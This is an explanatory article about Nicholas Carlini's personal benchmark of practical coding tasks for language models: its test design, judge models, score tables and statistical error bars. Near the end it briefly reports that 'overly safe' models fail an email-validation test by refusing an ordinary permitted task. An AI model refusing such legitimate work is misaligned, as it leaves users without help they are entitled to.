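# Nicholas Carlini's personal benchmark of practical tasks for language models

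## What is the benchmark, and why did Carlini make his own?

Yet Another Applied LLM Benchmark is a collection of nearly 100 automatic tests for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, took the tests from his own conversations with language models and released them as open-source code on GitHub on 19 February 2024. *My benchmark for large language models* (2024), a blog post he published the same day, explains why he wanted his own benchmark.

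Carlini specialises in attacks on machine-learning systems. He worked at Google DeepMind when he released the benchmark, but it was a personal project unconnected to his employer. He left for the AI company Anthropic in March 2025, as he announced in *Career Update* (2025), and still worked there in February 2026.

A language model, or LLM, is a program trained on large amounts of text that answers written requests, called prompts, including requests for computer code. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. In Carlini's benchmark, each task, or test case, consists of a prompt, steps for processing the model's answer, and a check that decides whether it passes. He writes the test cases in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small notation made for one job. Most often the software runs the model's code in a container, an isolated and disposable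 environment where faulty code cannot harm the user's machine. When no simple check will work, as with a drawing, a second language model, called the judge model, examines the output. A few test cases are multi-turn tests, in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. A model's pass rate on a test case is the share of runs in which it passes, and its overall score is the average over all test cases.

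Most of the tests concern programming, and Carlini sorts his requests to models into three kinds. The first is to start a new project from a written description. One test requires a C program that draws an American flag as a bitmap image, because he had an idea for a contest in deliberately unreadable C code and needed a minimal image generator to start from. The second is to change working code, such as by rewriting a Python function as an equivalent but faster one in C. The third is to answer a question that is hard to look up because he doesn't know the right keywords. For example, Python programmers can define what the plus sign does to their own objects by writing a method named `__add__`. Carlini wanted the corresponding name for ~, so he asked a model which "thing" he should use for ~, "kind of like how `__add__` is for +".

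In the notes that accompany the code, *Yet Another Applied LLM Benchmark* (2023), Carlini says he left out much of what he uses models for, especially specific changes to large blocks of code, because a program cannot check the answers. When a real request depended too heavily on its context, he wrote a new question that kept its essence. He also added a few tests for fun, including one in which the model turns film titles into emoji.

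### Exam questions and real requests

Carlini's main complaint about existing benchmarks is that they resemble homework, which is not what he uses language models for. In a 2024 interview with the podcast Latent Space, he said that researchers had for years measured progress on tasks nobody needed done, such as telling apart hundreds of dog breeds in small images, because progress on those tasks went along with better models in general. He thinks that was fine when nobody used the models. But once he was using them, one developer after another would announce the best score yet on some benchmark, and he still could not tell whether he should switch.

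*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a later experiment, gives some idea of how much a model's exam score can differ from the results people get when they use it. The study took 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark with exam-style questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4o and the weaker Llama-3.1-8b each answered every question 50 times alone. In the main study, 650 paid online workers each answered a few questions unaided and nine more with the help of one of the models, which they could prompt however they liked. They earned a bonus of ten cents per correct answer. The main study and two pilot studies produced 7,336 conversations.

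When the model answered alone with a single letter, a common test format, its accuracy differed from that of people using it by 21 percentage points on average. The difference fell to 10 points when the model could answer in free text. Answering alone in free text, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points. People using GPT-4o beat people using Llama by only 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot, and by 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. Someone comparing the two models by their exam scores would have expected these users to benefit much more from GPT-4o than they did.

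The way people ask questions explains much of this. For the exam score to carry over, workers would have to pass on the question nearly word for word, receive an answer and submit it, and they did so in only 34% of conversations. Others left out facts that the problem needed, or asked a related but different question. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o, working alone, had answered the question correctly every time. The model gave the correct answer in only 36% of those conversations.

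This only partly supports Carlini. The workers were still answering exam questions assigned by the researchers, so the study changed who asked the model but not the subject matter. Carlini's complaint is about subject matter. He objects that a model may do well at college physics and badly at turning Python into C, which *ChatBench* doesn't test. It does show that wording matters a great deal, at least for those two models and for question answering. This is a limitation for Carlini's benchmark too, because the prompts are in his own wording. They are a better guide for him than for other programmers, who will leave out different details. Carlini warns readers that their questions may differ from his, and he says he made new tests as easy as possible to add so that they could write their own.

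### Recall and reasoning

Carlini also writes, "I just want the right answer." He says he doesn't care whether a model memorised the reply to someone else's identical question or reasoned its way through a problem it had never seen.

A user has little reason to care whether a model recalls an answer or works it out. A programmer who needs the name of a Python method gains nothing if the model derives it, and a working function is just as useful if the model recalled it. A scientist, however, wants to use the test to draw conclusions about tasks outside it. A model that has worked out an unfamiliar problem will probably manage similar ones, whereas a model that reproduces a stored solution may fail when the details change. This is why researchers worry about contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, which can raise a score without improving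 the underlying ability.

Carlini can ignore the difference between memory and reasoning only while the models have not memorised the benchmark itself, though he does not spell out this limit. He runs his tests to decide which model to use for future requests, which will not be copies of past ones. A model that has learned common facts about Python from the web will still have them next month, but if it has memorised the answers in Carlini's test files, its passes do little to predict how it will handle new requests. Several tests were safe from this at first because they call for work in an assembly language (a notation close to a processor's own instructions) that Carlini had just invented, so no model could have seen it before he published.

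### Asking without preparation

Most of Carlini's prompts are the questions as he first typed them, ambiguities included. Prompt engineering, the practice of rewording a request to get a better answer, had produced some odd advice by early 2024. People had suggested telling the model that it is an expert, promising it a large tip, threatening to kill a kitten, or urging it to take a deep breath and think step by step. Carlini mocks this advice in his post and follows none of it.

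Carlini presents his simple prompts as laziness, but he also has an argument for them. He recalled on Latent Space that when he told people who build models that one of them had not been useful, they usually replied that he was using it wrong. His answer is that a model saves him no time if phrasing the request takes longer than doing the job by hand. He calls it "really useful" to know the most a model can do with elaborate prompting, but he also wants a separate measure of how it does when nobody makes that effort. One of the hosts added that developers would report MMLU scores with 5, 25 or even 50 worked examples in the prompt, which no ordinary user supplies.

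Plain prompting affects how to interpret a failure. Carlini warns that a failed test case reveals little, because his question may have been unclear, or the model may have written correct code under a function name that his check did not expect. A pass reveals more, since nobody writes a working Rust program by luck. This is right if the goal is to learn what a model is capable of. But Carlini also wants to show how a model copes with his questions as he types them. For that purpose, failures caused by his vague wording should count, and only those caused by a faulty check are noise.

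In ordinary use, it also matters whether a model gets the same thing right every time, which plain prompting does not test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and across the variants. Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time.

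Kelly and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Carlini's benchmark measures something in between. He doesn't try to coax out the best answer, but he runs each test only once, so his results can't show whether a model would succeed every time, which matters to someone who gives it the same chore every day. We can't assume the drop would be the same size on his tests, because Kelly and colleagues started only from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers they recorded were failures of visual perception, while Carlini's tests are mostly about code and text.

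Carlini has since tested what models can "just barely achieve", which is a different question from the one he had in 2024. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, from February 2026, describes this "capability benchmark", in which 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) at a cost of just under $20,000. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and feedback that let the models work without him.

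### Protection through obscurity

Carlini also told Latent Space that developers can easily get a high score on a particular benchmark by finding data that resembles the test and training on it. They have little reason to do this for a benchmark few people have heard of, so its scores are less likely to be inflated.

SWE-bench Verified is a well-known test made up of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and must change the project's code so that a set of hidden tests passes. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed the problems, and developers across the industry reported their scores on it. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic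 and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or of the human-written fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only one task's ID number, produced details of the problem and its fix, including line numbers. OpenAI also found signs that models did better on problems that had been in their training data.

The company reported a second defect, unrelated to training data. Its engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved reliably, and judged 59.4% of them materially flawed. Because of that selection, the figure does not apply to all 500 problems. Many of the hidden tests required details that were missing from the task description, in one case the name of a function. Two years earlier, Carlini had warned of the same fault in his own, much smaller benchmark.

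It is harder to conclude from SWE-bench Verified that an obscure benchmark is safe. Its problems and their fixes were public, and developers train on public code, so contamination did not require anyone to cheat. Carlini's tests are also public code, and his table of results links to each model's answers, including the correct ones. Developers have no motive to train for an obscure test, but they can still pick it up when they collect training data in bulk.

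In the interview, someone began to object that Carlini had weakened this protection by publishing the benchmark. He replied that he had never hoped other people would use his tests, and said, "You should make your benchmark." If even one person in a thousand did so, he said, there would be hundreds of new benchmarks, and readers could look up the results of someone who does similar work. He thinks people otherwise usually try five toy questions on a new model and go by their impression, and that a hundred automatic questions are much better evidence.

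This concedes the point about his own tests. It is still sound advice, but it leaves open whether people should share their tests or keep them private. OpenAI recommends privately written tests, and anyone who follows Carlini's example can keep theirs on their own machine, where no developer will collect them. But a private benchmark can't help strangers who do similar work, so each author has to give up some of the protection or some of the sharing. Researchers can partly detect afterwards whether a model has trained on a published benchmark, and Carlini works on such methods himself. One that he mentioned checks whether the order of a benchmark's questions makes a difference to a model. The order is arbitrary, so if it makes a difference, the model has probably trained on the published file.

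### The uses he rules out

In his post, Carlini says it matters whether a model can do something even if nobody ever asks for it, but "that's why academic benchmarks exist", and his is not one of them. In the notes with the code, under the heading "What this is not", he rules out using the benchmark to decide which model is more capable, more factual, less biased or less harmful than another. He tells researchers they probably should not cite it in a paper to show that their new model is better, because the tests cover a very narrow set of abilities.

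Several people had asked anyway, so he added that anyone who goes ahead must state the exact version of the code they used, because he edits test cases without warning and had already done so more than once.

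## How does one of the tests work?

The simplest test case checks whether a model can write a program that prints "hello world", the traditional first exercise in programming. In his post, Carlini writes it as one line of code:

```
"Write hello world in python" >> LLMRun() >> PythonRun() >> SubstringEvaluator("hello world")
```

Carlini reads `>>` as "and then do". The line starts with the prompt, which `LLMRun()` sends to the model under test. `PythonRun()` then runs the program the model returns. The model passes if `SubstringEvaluator("hello world")` finds those words in the program's output.

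Carlini simplified the line for his readers. The prompt in his published code puts "hello world" in quotation marks and also asks for a one-sentence explanation of the program. Without the quotation marks, a model might print "Hello, World!", which the search would miss because of the comma. Nobody grades the explanation, but Python can't run an answer that mixes code and prose, so a further step, `ExtractCode()`, separates out the code.

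Carlini describes this step as a function that extracts the first block of code, but it can also call a language model. Adkins (2024), in *Practical Benchmarking for LLMs*, printed every stage of a hello-world run in which the answer didn't mark where the code ended and the explanation began. The software sent the whole answer to a model with instructions to return only the code and, in capital letters, not to modify it. If the extracting model corrected a mistake, the model under test would get the credit. The copying isn't always exact. In a log that Carlini published, the extracted program starts with a standard opening line that wasn't in the model's answer, though it did no harm.

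### Building the chain in Python

In ordinary Python, `>>` shifts the binary digits of a whole number to the right, so `8 >> 1` gives 4. But programmers can redefine it for their own objects. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, explained in November 2024 how the benchmark does this. When `>>` follows an object that has a method called `__rshift__`, Python calls that method. A plain string has no such method, so at the start of the chain Python calls `__rrshift__` on the object to the right instead. `LLMRun()` has this method, so a test can start with a prompt in quotation marks.

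Each `>>` joins two steps into a larger one. When the test runs, the larger step runs its left half and passes the output to its right half, as an error message in Adkins's notebook shows. Carlini also redefined `|` to mean that either of two checks is enough, and `&` to mean that both must succeed. Python applies `>>` before `|` and `&`, so combined checks need brackets.

### Why the code runs in a container

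Some tests ask the model to rename or move files. Carlini thinks buggy code will probably damage a computer by accident at some point, though he doesn't expect a model to wipe his disk out of malice. The container, which the software deletes when the test ends, protects the computer. It also gives every model the same starting conditions, which matters because some tests assume a fresh installation of the Ubuntu operating system with particular software. To run the tests without the container, a user must switch on a setting whose name begins `I_HAVE_BLIND_FAITH_IN_LLMS`.

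### The American flag

The flag test has more steps, and each can fail. Carlini's code prompts the model for a C program that produces an American flag as a BMP file, a simple image format with a header that gives the dimensions, followed by the pixels. The program must send the image to standard output, where a program's text normally appears, and the test software keeps that output as raw bytes. It then sends the image to a judge model with the question "What flag is shown in this image?" The model under test passes if the judge's reply contains "United States" or "USA". The published code also accepts "America", so "the American flag" counts. An easier version uses the Italian flag, which has only three plain bands.

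Some programs fail before the judge receives an image. One in Carlini's logs saved its picture to a file and sent nothing to standard output. Another wrote the numbers in the header with their bytes in the wrong order, so the image software read a palette of 33,554,432 colours instead of 2 and rejected the file. These failures are fair, since the prompt said where the image should go and Carlini needed a program that writes correct BMP files.

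Other programs produce a readable image of the wrong thing. In one run Carlini logged, the program drew 200 rows of pixels but declared a height of 40, so most of the picture was missing, and the judge called it too small to identify. In another run, the program drew three rectangles with no stars or stripes, and the judge described a combination of the flags of Haiti and France.

The string search can also pass an answer that should fail. In one run that Carlini logged, the judge described an altered version of the flag and added that the design was "not an official flag of the United States". In another, it named the United States of the Ionian Islands, a nineteenth-century British protectorate. Both replies contain "United States", so both runs passed. The judge gave these answers because of errors in the two programs' code. Both programs put the field of stars in the lower left corner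 instead of the upper left, and the second also swapped red and blue, which made the stripes blue and white.

So Carlini's rule that a pass reveals more than a failure has to be applied with some care. Both programs wrote valid BMP files, which is the main skill the test covers and roughly what he wanted for his contest entry, but neither drew the American flag.

In a related test, the language model must write a Python program that writes an image of a red triangle byte by byte. Carlini requires the judge's description to contain both "triangle" and "red". The search also matches letters inside longer words, so "a blue-colored triangle" would pass because "colored" ends in "red".

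### How reliable is the judge?

Carlini admits that the flag check isn't perfect, but he argues that "verification is usually easier than generation". That is plausible here, because recognising a flag takes much less skill than writing a C program that draws one. He also keeps the judge's questions as simple as possible.

He recommends GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. He reports, without giving figures, that the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo gave almost identical results but was less reliable in a few cases. Only a few of the tests need a judge, so even a poor one couldn't change the overall score much. GPT-3.5 Turbo can't process images, so the comparison doesn't apply to the flag test.

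Carlini told Latent Space that he had inspected the judgements and found them "almost always correct". He said he would accept any accuracy better than roughly random, because the alternative was to leave such tasks out. That is a low standard when there are only a few judgements, because random errors average out over hundreds, but one mistake among a few can decide how a model does on a particular kind of task. The test that turns film titles into emoji has a different weakness. Carlini has the same model turn the emoji back into titles, so a pass shows that the model can read its own emoji, but a person might not understand them.

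Later research supports asking a judge narrow questions. In *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), three judge models graded 16 models, including themselves, on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When the judges gave each answer a single mark from 1 to 10, one pair agreed on the rank of only 7 of the 16 models. When they instead answered yes or no to about 13 specific criteria per conversation, every pair agreed on at least 14 ranks, and on all 16 after the researchers removed useless or unreliable criteria. The judges may share the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove them right, but it suggests that Carlini's simple questions matter more than his choice of judge.

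The flag question is narrow but open-ended, so it doesn't reveal the expected answer. A judge asked "Is this the American flag?" might agree. The drawback is that the software has to search free text for the right words, which is how the Ionian Islands passed.

### Letting the model act more than once

One of the multi-turn tests uses Git, a program that records successive versions of code. Each saved change is called a commit, and a project can have several branches, or parallel lines of commits. Carlini's code sets up a small project with a main branch and a second one, called "other", that has two commits of its own. The first commit adds a file named `c`, and the second adds a file named `d`. The model must copy only the first commit onto the main branch. In the prompt, Carlini says he has forgotten the name of the other branch, so the model must also find the name. It may give only one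 command at a time.

After each answer, the software runs the model's command in the container and sends back the output with a request for the next command. It stops when the task is complete or the model runs out of rounds. The simplified example in Carlini's post allows four rounds, and the published code allows six. In a log from early 2025, Carlini recorded a run that took three rounds. The model listed the branches, looked up the oldest commit that the main branch lacked, and copied it. On a second attempt, it combined the last two commands and finished in two rounds.

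Carlini ran the same test five times with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and the model passed four times. In the failed run, it listed the commits, which Git prints newest first, and copied the top one, which was the wrong commit. It spent its last three rounds reviewing the result and printing "Task complete." The check caught the mistake because it examines the project itself rather than the model's report.

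Carlini told Latent Space that the check looks at the commit history, but the published code only inspects the files. It requires `c` and an existing file `e` to have the right contents, and `d` to be absent. A model could therefore pass by creating `c` by hand, without copying any commit.

One of the podcast's hosts raised a broader objection, that people use chat models in long exchanges, which reveal much more about a model than a single answer does. The host asked how Carlini could test conversations like his own, which run to perhaps 20 turns. Carlini agreed. He said he has far fewer tests of long conversations than his own habits would call for, because they are hard to score, and that he would like to see more of them.

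The Git test is possible because the model exchanges messages with a computer, whose replies are determined by the commands it receives. In a conversation, Carlini's next message depends on what the model has just written, so a test would have to script his replies or have another model imitate him. He could automate some of them, since he mentioned in the interview that when a model's code fails, he often just pastes the error message back, and a program can do that too. *Prosa* doesn't solve the harder problem of simulating a user's other replies. Half of its conversations have several turns, but Malaquias Junior and colleagues keep the earlier turns as they were in the original chat, so a model doesn't have to continue from its own earlier answers.

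### Rules for new tests

Carlini invites other people to contribute tests, on five conditions:

- A program must be able to check the answer.
- The test must finish quickly, since he doesn't want to wait several minutes for one result.
- The author must not try the test on language models while writing it.
- A pass must demonstrate an interesting ability, which rules out trick questions meant to make models fail.
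- The test must not download large amounts of data, because other people would have to pay for that every time it runs.

The third condition is the least obvious. A model's answers vary from run to run, and Carlini thinks that an author can get most behaviours out of a model with enough trial and error. If someone rewords a question until GPT-4 passes, other models are then tested on wording fitted to GPT-4. The result also no longer shows what happens when a person types the question for the first time, which is what Carlini wants to know.

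He is equally strict about corrections to the tests, and accepts one only if a test is objectively wrong, for example if it treats 6 as a prime number. One question is how to make a piece of code load a language model "with lm head", and the answer he expects is `AutoModelForCausalLM`. A class called `AutoModelWithLMHead` also exists, but he doesn't accept it because it wasn't what he was looking for, which is reasonable in a personal benchmark.

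The test about ~ seems to be broken even by this standard. It accepts both `__inv__` and `__invert__`, and Carlini's notes give `__inv__` as the answer he expects, but Python only looks for `__invert__` when it applies ~ to an object.

### What a program can't check

The first condition excludes much of what Carlini does with language models. Latent Space lists the twelve uses he described in his August 2024 post "How I Use AI". Several have close counterparts in the benchmark, such as looking up how a programming library works, fixing errors, starting a project and solving one-off problems. Others, such as building whole applications, simplifying code and learning from the model as a tutor, are much harder to score.

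Learning is a good example. Carlini had never used Docker, a popular container program, until he needed a safe place to run code written by models. He had a model teach him, interrupting to ask about any term he didn't know. He estimates that ten minutes of such questions can replace several hours of working things out. A test that searches for a string can't detect the understanding of Docker he gained.

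An automatic check can also reject an answer that Carlini would have found useful. In his security work, he has used a model to turn compiled code back into readable Python. The result didn't run and had many faults, but he called it an immediate win because it showed him which parts to study by hand. The benchmark has a similar test, which a model passes only if the recovered code works.

*Prosa* seems to show the same limitation on a much larger scale. Malaquias Junior and colleagues started with 3.2 million conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and kept 1,000. Most of the reduction came from their first filter, which mainly selected Portuguese conversations from Brazil and left 3,889. Later filters removed conversations that were too short, too long, too similar or too easy. The researchers write that real logs often contain tasks whose outcome nobody can reliably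 verify, but they dropped only 44 of the 1,399 conversations left near the end, about 3%, for lacking a clear request that a judge could evaluate.

A judge with a list of criteria can apparently grade most of what people ask, including many requests that Carlini's methods can't handle. But someone has to write the criteria. In *Prosa*, a language model wrote them, and the researchers threw out 35%. Carlini could extend his benchmark this way, but he would have to rely on the judge for much more than naming a flag.

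## How did models score, and what do the scores mean?

By May 2024 Carlini had listed scores for seven models in the notes that accompany his code.

| Model | Developer | Score, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 49% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 43% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic | 33% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 27% |
| Mistral Medium | Mistral | 24% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Google | 18% |

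In spring 2025 Carlini put a newer table online, with six models and a separate result for every test.

| Model | Developer | Score, spring 2025 | Runs per test | Points out of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-reasoner | DeepSeek | 71% | 1 | 100 |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 70% | 2 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 69% | 1 | 97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 67% | 2 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 48% | 5 | 67.4 |
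| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 44% | 5 | 62.4 |

Carlini does not appear to have published any scores since, and all of these models are old by late-2026 standards. The newest model in the second table is dated 25 March 2025. By then Carlini had moved to Anthropic, whose two models came fourth and last.

The second table has 140 rows, one for each test. A model's points on a test are the fraction of its runs that passed, so one pass in two runs earns half a point. The score is the sum of these points divided by 140. DeepSeek-reasoner came first, passing 100 tests for a score of 71.4%. o3-mini came second with 99 points, or 70.7%, which the table shows as 70% because it drops the decimals.

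Only GPT-4o appears in both tables. It scored 49% and 48%, which suggests that the tests had not become much easier or harder overall. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had updated the model and Carlini had changed the tests. He counted nearly 100 tests in February 2024, and Willison (2024), in *6th November 2024*, reported over 100. The 140 rows from 2025 include many variants of the same task and have only 113 different descriptions.

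### The hard tasks of 2024, a year later

In February 2024 Carlini was surprised that no model he tested could identify a uuencoded file. Uuencoding is an old way of writing a binary file as ordinary text. He told Latent Space that a model had recognised the format of about 99% of the 1990s files he was sorting, but mistook a few uuencoded ones for base64, a newer encoding with the same purpose. By spring 2025, DeepSeek-reasoner, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro could identify and decode uuencoded text. GPT-4o identified it in all five runs but never decoded it. The two Claude models failed at both tasks.

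Another of his favourite questions was what the C expression `-~++*x--` does. Suppose `x` points to a memory location that holds 5.

1. `x--` passes on the current location and then moves `x` back by one place.
2. `*` fetches the number at the original location, which is 5.
3. `++` raises that number to 6.
4. `~` flips all its binary digits. For any whole number n this gives −n − 1, so 6 becomes −7.
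5. `-` reverses the sign, and the result is 7.

The expression gives the original number plus 2. Carlini wrote in 2024 that very few models got this right. The 2025 table has two tests of this kind, and the top four models passed both in every run, except that o3-mini failed once. GPT-4o passed once in ten runs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku never did.

The problem requires several small steps in the right order but no obscure knowledge, and developers had by then begun to train models to work through such steps. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1, which it offered under the name DeepSeek-reasoner. The company gave an earlier model hard problems and trained it to do more of whatever had led to right answers. This training may explain some of the improvement, though Carlini's table can't separate its effect from that of other changes in the models.

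Models improved less evenly on tests of his invented assembly language. In 2024 they rarely managed to write programs in it, or to write an interpreter (a program that runs such programs). In 2025 five of the six models passed one of the two program-writing tests at least once, but none passed the other. All but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working interpreter at least once when given a description of the language in words, but only DeepSeek-reasoner and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ever did so from an example. By then the tests had been public for a year, so the language may no longer have been new to the models.

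A model with a low total could still do well on individual tests. In the database test, the software passes whatever the model writes straight to a database and returns the reply, and the model has to find out how the data are organised before it can add a person. Most models in 2024 "just don't know how to handle this at all", Carlini wrote, although GPT-4 did fairly well. In 2025 the two models with the lowest totals, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, passed all five of their runs, while DeepSeek-reasoner and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all of theirs. Haiku was also the only model to pass every run of a test that asks for a fairly complex Python function in Numba, a tool that speeds up Python code. For someone choosing a model for one kind of work, the results on relevant tests are more useful than the total, although a single test is weak evidence.

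All six models failed the same 13 tests in every run. One requires a program that writes a JPEG image directly, which is much harder than writing a BMP file because a JPEG stores the picture in compressed form. In two others, the model must find mathematical errors in the source text of a research paper. Another requires a PNG image that other software identifies as a Linux program. The rest include more ordinary questions, such as what the browser error `ERR_BLOCKED_BY_ORB` means.

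### How much does the order mean?

Carlini runs the tests to predict how a model will handle his future requests. The 140 tests are then a sample from a much larger set of things he might ask, and another sample would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual way to estimate by how much. If a model passes a share p of n independent tests, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is

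√(p(1 − p) / n).

A score of 70% on 140 tests has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval extends roughly 8 points in each direction. DeepSeek-reasoner's interval runs from 64% to 79%, which includes the scores of the next three models.

This formula slightly understates the uncertainty in scores from small benchmarks. In simulations with 100 questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that the formula's 95% ranges contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 63% to 78% for 100 passes in 140 tests. The correction hardly matters here. A bigger worry is that Carlini did not choose his tests at random. He kept those that a program could check, and no formula accounts for the requests he left out.

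Miller points out that when two models answer the same questions, looking at the difference on each question gives a more precise comparison. Much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out, because an easy question helps both models. DeepSeek-reasoner and Gemini 2.5 Pro had different results on 37 tests, of which DeepSeek-reasoner passed 20 and Gemini passed 17. A fair coin tossed 37 times would split at least that unevenly about three times in four. The difference in their scores is 2.1 points, with a standard error of 4.3.

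*evalci* (2026) introduces a software library for testing whether differences between scores are statistically significant. It reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

Near-duplicates among Carlini's tests add to the problem, because the formula assumes that the tests are independent. Six rows are all described as shortening repetitive C functions. DeepSeek-reasoner passed four of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed one, and o3-mini earned half a point. First place depended on how many variants of this task Carlini included. Without these six rows, o3-mini would lead with 98.5 points out of 134, and DeepSeek-reasoner and Gemini would tie at 96.

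Miller recommends a standard error that accounts for related questions. If tests with identical descriptions count as related, the standard error rises modestly, from 3.8 to 4.0 points for DeepSeek-reasoner and from 3.9 to 4.5 for Gemini. Miller found that the same adjustment tripled the standard error on a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage.

Even if Carlini cares only about these particular tasks, the scores depend partly on luck, because a model's answers vary from run to run. In five runs, GPT-4o passed 45 tests every time, failed 50 every time, and had mixed results on the other 45. A single run would typically score about 2.3 points above or below its long-run average on the same tests. DeepSeek-reasoner and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran each test only once, so the 2.1-point gap between them could easily have gone the other way on a second run.

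GPT-4o's results also varied between runs. It averaged 48%, but passed only 32% of the tests in all five runs and 64% in at least one. The 32% figure matters for routine chores whose results nobody checks. The 64% figure is closer to what users can get if they can recognise a wrong answer and are willing to try again.

More runs reduce only the luck that varies from run to run. The five runs lowered GPT-4o's standard error from about 4.2 points to 3.7, but even unlimited runs would leave it near 3.5 because the choice of tests would stay the same. To learn more about how a model would handle future requests, Carlini would need more tests, preferably unlike the ones he has.

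The table supports ranking the top four models above the other two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lowest of the top four, beat GPT-4o by 19 points, nearly four times the standard error of the difference. The 3.6-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku is too small to rank those two, because the standard error is 3.1 even when they are compared test by test. These results were probably enough for Carlini's purposes, since they gave him good reason to prefer any of the top four to the other two, and to choose among the four on price, speed or the particular tasks he cared about.

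### What does a pass show, and what does a failure show?

Carlini's rule that a pass reveals more than a failure holds because models that lack the tested skill rarely pass. In an invented example, a model with a certain skill passes a test of it 60% of the time, because vague wording or an overly strict check makes the other attempts fail. A model without the skill passes 2% of the time. Before the test, the model is equally likely to have the skill or lack it.

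Out of 200 such models, 100 have the skill and 60 of those pass. Of the 100 without it, 2 pass. So 60 of the 62 models that pass have the skill, and a pass raises the probability that a model has it from 50% to 97%. The other 138 models fail, and 40 of them have the skill, so a failure lowers the probability only to 29%.

The rule depends on the assumption that an incapable model passes only 2% of the time. If the check were lax enough for such a model to pass 20% of the time, a pass would raise the probability that a model is capable to only 75%. The loose string searches in the flag test therefore weaken the kind of evidence Carlini relies on most.

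Repeating a test doesn't rule out failures caused by the test itself. If a model fails because the question is ambiguous, or because the check expects a particular function name, it will probably fail the same way every time. Five failures would almost prove that the model lacked the skill if the runs were independent, because a model with the skill would then fail all five only about 1% of the time.

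One row in the 2025 table seems to show models failing a task they could do. The task is to turn a list of indexes into "one-hot" vectors, rows of zeros with a single 1, using JAX, a Python library for numerical work. Claude 3.5 Haiku passed three times out of five. The other five models failed all 11 of their runs, although most of them did far better than Haiku overall. They probably had this basic skill but understood the question differently or wrote their answers in a form the check did not accept. In another test, the model has to pick out invalid email addresses, and Carlini warns in its description that "overly safe" models will fail. A model that fails for this reason has refused the task and may well know how to do it.

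A total doesn't reflect this, because a failure lowers it by as much as a pass raises it. DeepSeek-reasoner passed 20 tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed, and failed 17 that Gemini passed, so it led by three. On the invented figures above, Gemini would have the necessary skill for about six of those 20 tests, twice the gap between the totals, and DeepSeek-reasoner would have it for about five of the 17. A small difference between totals is therefore poor evidence about which model can do more. A list of the tests each model passed is better evidence, since it gives a fairly reliable minimum of what the model can do.

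A total also depends on the mix of tests. All six models passed 24 tests in every run. Without those tests, DeepSeek-reasoner would have scored 66% and GPT-4o 37%, with no change in either model's ability. For the same reason, totals from two personal benchmarks aren't comparable. *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark* (ezyang, 2025) describes a collection, based on Carlini's, that adds a task only after a leading model has failed it. A score of 40% there might be a better performance than 70% on Carlini's tests. This rule also puts the author's usual model at a disadvantage, since the test set is made up of tasks it failed.

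### Tests with flaws, and tests that change

A flawed test can also be too lenient. The check for the question about Python's `~` accepts the wrong name, `__inv__`, as well as the right one, `__invert__`, so a model can pass with a wrong answer. All six models passed this question in all 16 of their runs in 2025, and it's impossible to tell from the score alone how many gave advice that would work. The flaw affects at most one point in 140.

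The tests that every model failed deserve more suspicion. In one, the model has to "implement some string logic given a fuzzy description", and all 16 runs may have failed because the description was too fuzzy for anyone to follow. Ambiguity doesn't count as a defect under Carlini's rules for corrections, so an unclear question can stay in the benchmark permanently and lower every model's score by the same amount. This doesn't change the ranking, but it makes the models look less capable than they are.

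A test can come to measure something different even when nobody edits it. One test asks for the hidden dimension of Llama 2 70B, a measure of the internal size of a model Meta released in July 2023. Carlini calls the question "unfair" because it requires recent knowledge, and he included it to see how up to date a model was. By spring 2025, the information was nearly two years old and the test had become an ordinary question of fact, which five of the six models answered correctly every time.

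Carlini edits the tests without announcing the changes, so each score applies to only one version. His software stores each set of results in a folder named after the commit hash, which identifies the version. It can also rerun only the tests that have changed since a given version, so a user can update old results without paying to run the whole benchmark again.

The best score rose from 49% to 71% in less than a year. Readers can't tell how much of the rise came from changes to the tests, because the list of scores from May 2024 doesn't include a hash and the web address Carlini gave for the complete results now leads to the 2025 table.

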